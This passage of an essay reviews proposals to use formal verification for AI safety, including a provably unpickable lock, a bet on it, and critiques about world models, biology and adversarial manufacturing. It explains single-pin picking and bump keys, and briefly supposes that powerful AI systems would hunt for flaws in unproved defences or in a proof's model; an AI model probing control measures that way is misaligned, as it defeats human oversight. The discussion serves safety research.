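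Sensor noise makes the decision harder. If each speed reading can be wrong by up to 0.05 m/s, the braking measured over 0.1 seconds can be wrong by up to 1 m/s². A monitor that raises the alarm only when braking must be below 4 m/s² can miss brakes that deliver between 2 and 4. If it instead raises the alarm whenever braking might be below 4 m/s², it may go off when healthy brakes deliver 5. Measuring over half a second would reduce the error to 0.2 m/s², but a robot with good brakes would have stopped by then.

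Some failures have no useful fallback. A sensor that reports an open door can't undo a burglary, so a lock has to work without a fallback.

### A lock that nobody can pick

One project that Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed is a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. They would simulate lock designs and ways of picking them, verify human designs, and use AI to generate new designs with proofs. They also proposed a formal model of mechanical engineering, which the lock project would need.

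An ordinary pin tumbler lock has a cylinder, called the plug, that turns inside a fixed housing. Spring-loaded pins cross the boundary between the two and stop the plug from turning. Each pin is in two pieces, and the right key lifts every pin until the join is exactly at the boundary. With five pins and ten possible heights for each, there are 100,000 combinations.

A lock picker can set the pins one at a time because the holes for the pins are never perfectly in line. When the picker twists the plug gently, one pin jams before the others. The picker raises that pin until the join between its two parts reaches the boundary between the plug and the housing, and the plug turns slightly. Then the picker finds the next pin that jams. For a lock with five pins and ten possible heights per pin, this takes about 50 attempts, compared with 100,000 to try every combination.

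In a model with perfectly aligned holes, all the pins would jam at once, so the picker would learn nothing from them. A proof that this ideal lock resists the method would be correct, but a hobbyist could still open the factory-made copies. The model therefore has to include manufacturing tolerances.

The model also has to include fast motion. Omohundro mentions bump keys, which have every notch filed down. A tap with a mallet makes the pins jump, and for an instant the plug can turn. A proof that covered only slow movements would not rule out this attack. A realistic model would need to include springs, friction, impacts, bending and wear, and allow for parts that vary slightly from one copy to the next.

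Omohundro's preferred designs physically separate the part that senses the key from the part that checks it. For example, a lock could copy the key's shape to an internal part, close off the keyhole, and only then test the copy. The picker would learn only whether each complete attempt had succeeded. This would make the proof much easier. It would have to show that nothing the picker does at the keyhole can affect or reveal the checking part, but it would not have to account for every touch of the pick.

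### What counts as picking

No working lock satisfies the property "no movement of a tool in the keyhole opens the lock", because a tool shaped like the key opens it. The property has to limit what the attacker knows, perhaps by requiring that no tool does better than trying keys at random. An attacker could still open a lock that meets this requirement by trying every key, which takes under three hours if there are 1,000 possible keys and each takes ten seconds to try.

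Online commenters on the proposal raised further cases. One asked about an electronic key with adjustable notches and pressure sensors. Another wanted to settle in advance whether a custom-built device counts if it opens the lock without damage, and suggested excluding a robot arm that takes the key from its owner's pocket. A third replied that finding a sound definition is a large part of the project, so an arbiter should judge it afterwards.

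Omohundro answered that any security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers. He is right, but people have to choose that class, and a burglar can use a tool they left out.

### The bet

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had offered to bet against the library of bounds in the previous section, made a similar offer about the lock. Ben Goldhaber accepted, and they agreed on Goldhaber's $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. The terms were:

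- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified design for a mechanical lock, if the verification doesn't establish that the lock can't be mechanically picked, or if fewer than three consistent copies exist.
- If the project passes that stage, Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027 if experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock and failed, for example in an open challenge at the hacker conference DEF CON. Hatfield-Dodds wins if an attempt succeeds.
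- If it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or if no expert makes a credible attempt, both give half their stake to charity.

They also agreed that the design must allow at least 1,000 distinct secure keys and that the pickers may study it in advance. A member of the team that runs LessWrong agreed to arbitrate and expected to follow the team's majority vote.

At these odds, Goldhaber would break even with a 1 in 11 chance of winning, so accepting the bet doesn't mean he thought success was likely.

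In early October 2026, the bet was still open and no qualifying design appeared to have been published. If none appears by 31 December, Hatfield-Dodds will win by default. That would be evidence that the project is harder or less attractive than its supporters hoped, but only weak evidence that such a lock is impossible.

A win for Goldhaber would leave questions about manufacturing. If experts failed to open three randomly chosen copies, the 95% upper limit on the share of pickable copies would still be 63%. Most of the confidence would have to come from the proof, together with measurements showing that each copy is within the tolerances the proof assumes.

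### Dickson's critique

A lock has only a few dozen parts. Andrew Dickson argued on LessWrong in August 2024 that formal verification can't give strong guarantees about the AI threats that people worry about most. He saw several obstacles:

- Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, so any proof is about an approximation.
- The most serious threats are too complex to model. Nobody can calculate, for instance, whether an arbitrary DNA sequence would harm people.
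- Even perfect rules need initial conditions, and nobody can measure the state of the real world completely enough.

Omohundro replied that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity do give physicists a complete formal theory of everyday phenomena. Engineers ground their own models and design rules in that theory and in experiments. He also argued that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because people can design systems whose safety is provable.

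The claim about physics led to a long side argument. One commenter objected that engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and usually take them from measurements at the larger scale. The commenter thought that someone who knew only quantum field theory could not predict how water freezes under pressure. Another replied that physicists know what each approximation leaves out and can check whether it matters. This second commenter was defending only the claim about physics, and "probably" agreed with the first about formal verification.

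For machines like the robot, Omohundro doesn't need the claim about fundamental physics. The proof assumes only that braking is at least 4 m/s², which engineers can test without deriving friction from quantum theory. Initial conditions aren't a serious obstacle either, because the invariant v² ≤ 8p covers infinitely many starting states and the engineers only have to show that the robot starts in one of them.

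Dickson's objection is much stronger for biology, where nobody has a comparable inequality that separates harmless sequences from dangerous ones. Omohundro conceded that AI can't yet tell whether a DNA sequence is harmful. He proposed that synthesis machines should make only sequences that a governing body has approved and cryptographically signed. A proof could then show that the machine makes only approved sequences, while biologists decide which ones to approve. This is a reasonable use of a proof, but the proof would still hold if the biologists approved a dangerous sequence and the machine made it.

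Another commenter made a similar distinction for software. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. Proving that the program never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server is much harder, because that requires a model of every system the program might contact.

### Replies in 2025

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that if a proof relies on a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather put that effort directly into working out what could go wrong. He likes formal verification as one method among several. He also criticises what he takes to be a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro to require DNA synthesis machines to prove each sequence safe for humans. He thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

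Omohundro answered in 2025 that he and Tegmark had meant only the approved list. He also repeated their argument that proof is necessary because powerful AI systems will find the flaws in anything unproved. This argument doesn't answer the objection about the model, because such a system could also look for places where the model is wrong.

The October 2025 essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* argues that proofs of software give assurance that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. It supports using these proofs to harden important software, such as programs for logging in to remote computers, but says the defences around each verified part are likely to have holes.

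### An adversary beneath the model

Omohundro himself gave one of the hardest cases. Mechanical engineers have good models of how steel beams bend, but an adversary who can interfere with the beams' manufacture can make those models false. The equations are still right for sound steel, but the beams are no longer made of sound steel, so Dickson's complaint about incomplete rules doesn't quite describe this problem.

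Random testing is a poor defence against an adversary. Suppose an inspector breaks 300 beams from a batch of 10,000 and finds them all strong. The inspector can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the batch, or about 100 beams, are weak. An adversary who had weakened only ten beams would have had a 74% chance of escaping the inspection, and could then try to have those ten installed where a failure would do the most damage.

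Engineers can instead load every beam beyond its working load before using it. This catches a beam that is already too weak but can miss a small crack that will grow over years of use. They can also monitor strain, although a brittle beam may break with little warning.

Omohundro's own remedy is to include such vulnerabilities in the formal model. For a structure with 40 beams, engineers could prove that it stays up if any two beams fail, which means checking 780 pairs. This is the kind of design for verifiability that he recommends, and it protects against an adversary who can reach only two beams, but not against one who controls the steel mill that made all 40. Buying from several mills makes the attack harder, but it adds the assumption that the mills are independent, which someone has to investigate. The same problem arises when a factory makes a chip from a verified circuit design.

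For devices that hold secrets, Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that senses tampering and erases its cryptographic keys. If a synthesis machine can't run without those keys, tampering makes it useless instead of dangerous. A beam can't be protected this way, because it has to keep carrying its load. Tamper sensing has the same timing problem as the robot's brakes, because the chip has to detect the attack and finish erasing the keys before the attacker can read them. For the most secure infrastructure, Omohundro wants guarantees against any agent that obeys the laws of physics. Such an agent could melt the lock, so a guarantee that strong would have to be about something like the secrecy of the key rather than whether the door stays shut.

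Omohundro has also suggested that makers of self-driving cars should supply machine-checkable certificates covering every level of the system. Buyers would still need inspectors they trust, because a checker could confirm that the recorded brake measurements satisfy the inequality in the proof, but not that anyone took those measurements on the car being sold.

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proposes enforcing safety limits physically, so that they hold whatever state the software is in. One reason Young gives is that any specification of an ambiguous idea such as "harm" is necessarily incomplete. For the robot, the physical limits might be a motor that can't drive it faster than 2 m/s and a buffer in front of the wall. If the robot weighs 50 kg, the buffer has to absorb 100 joules, and engineers can test that by crashing the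 robot into it at full speed. Protecting the wall then no longer depends on the controller, its rounding or its compiler. The buffer still needs regular inspection, and anyone who could weaken a beam could also weaken the buffer.
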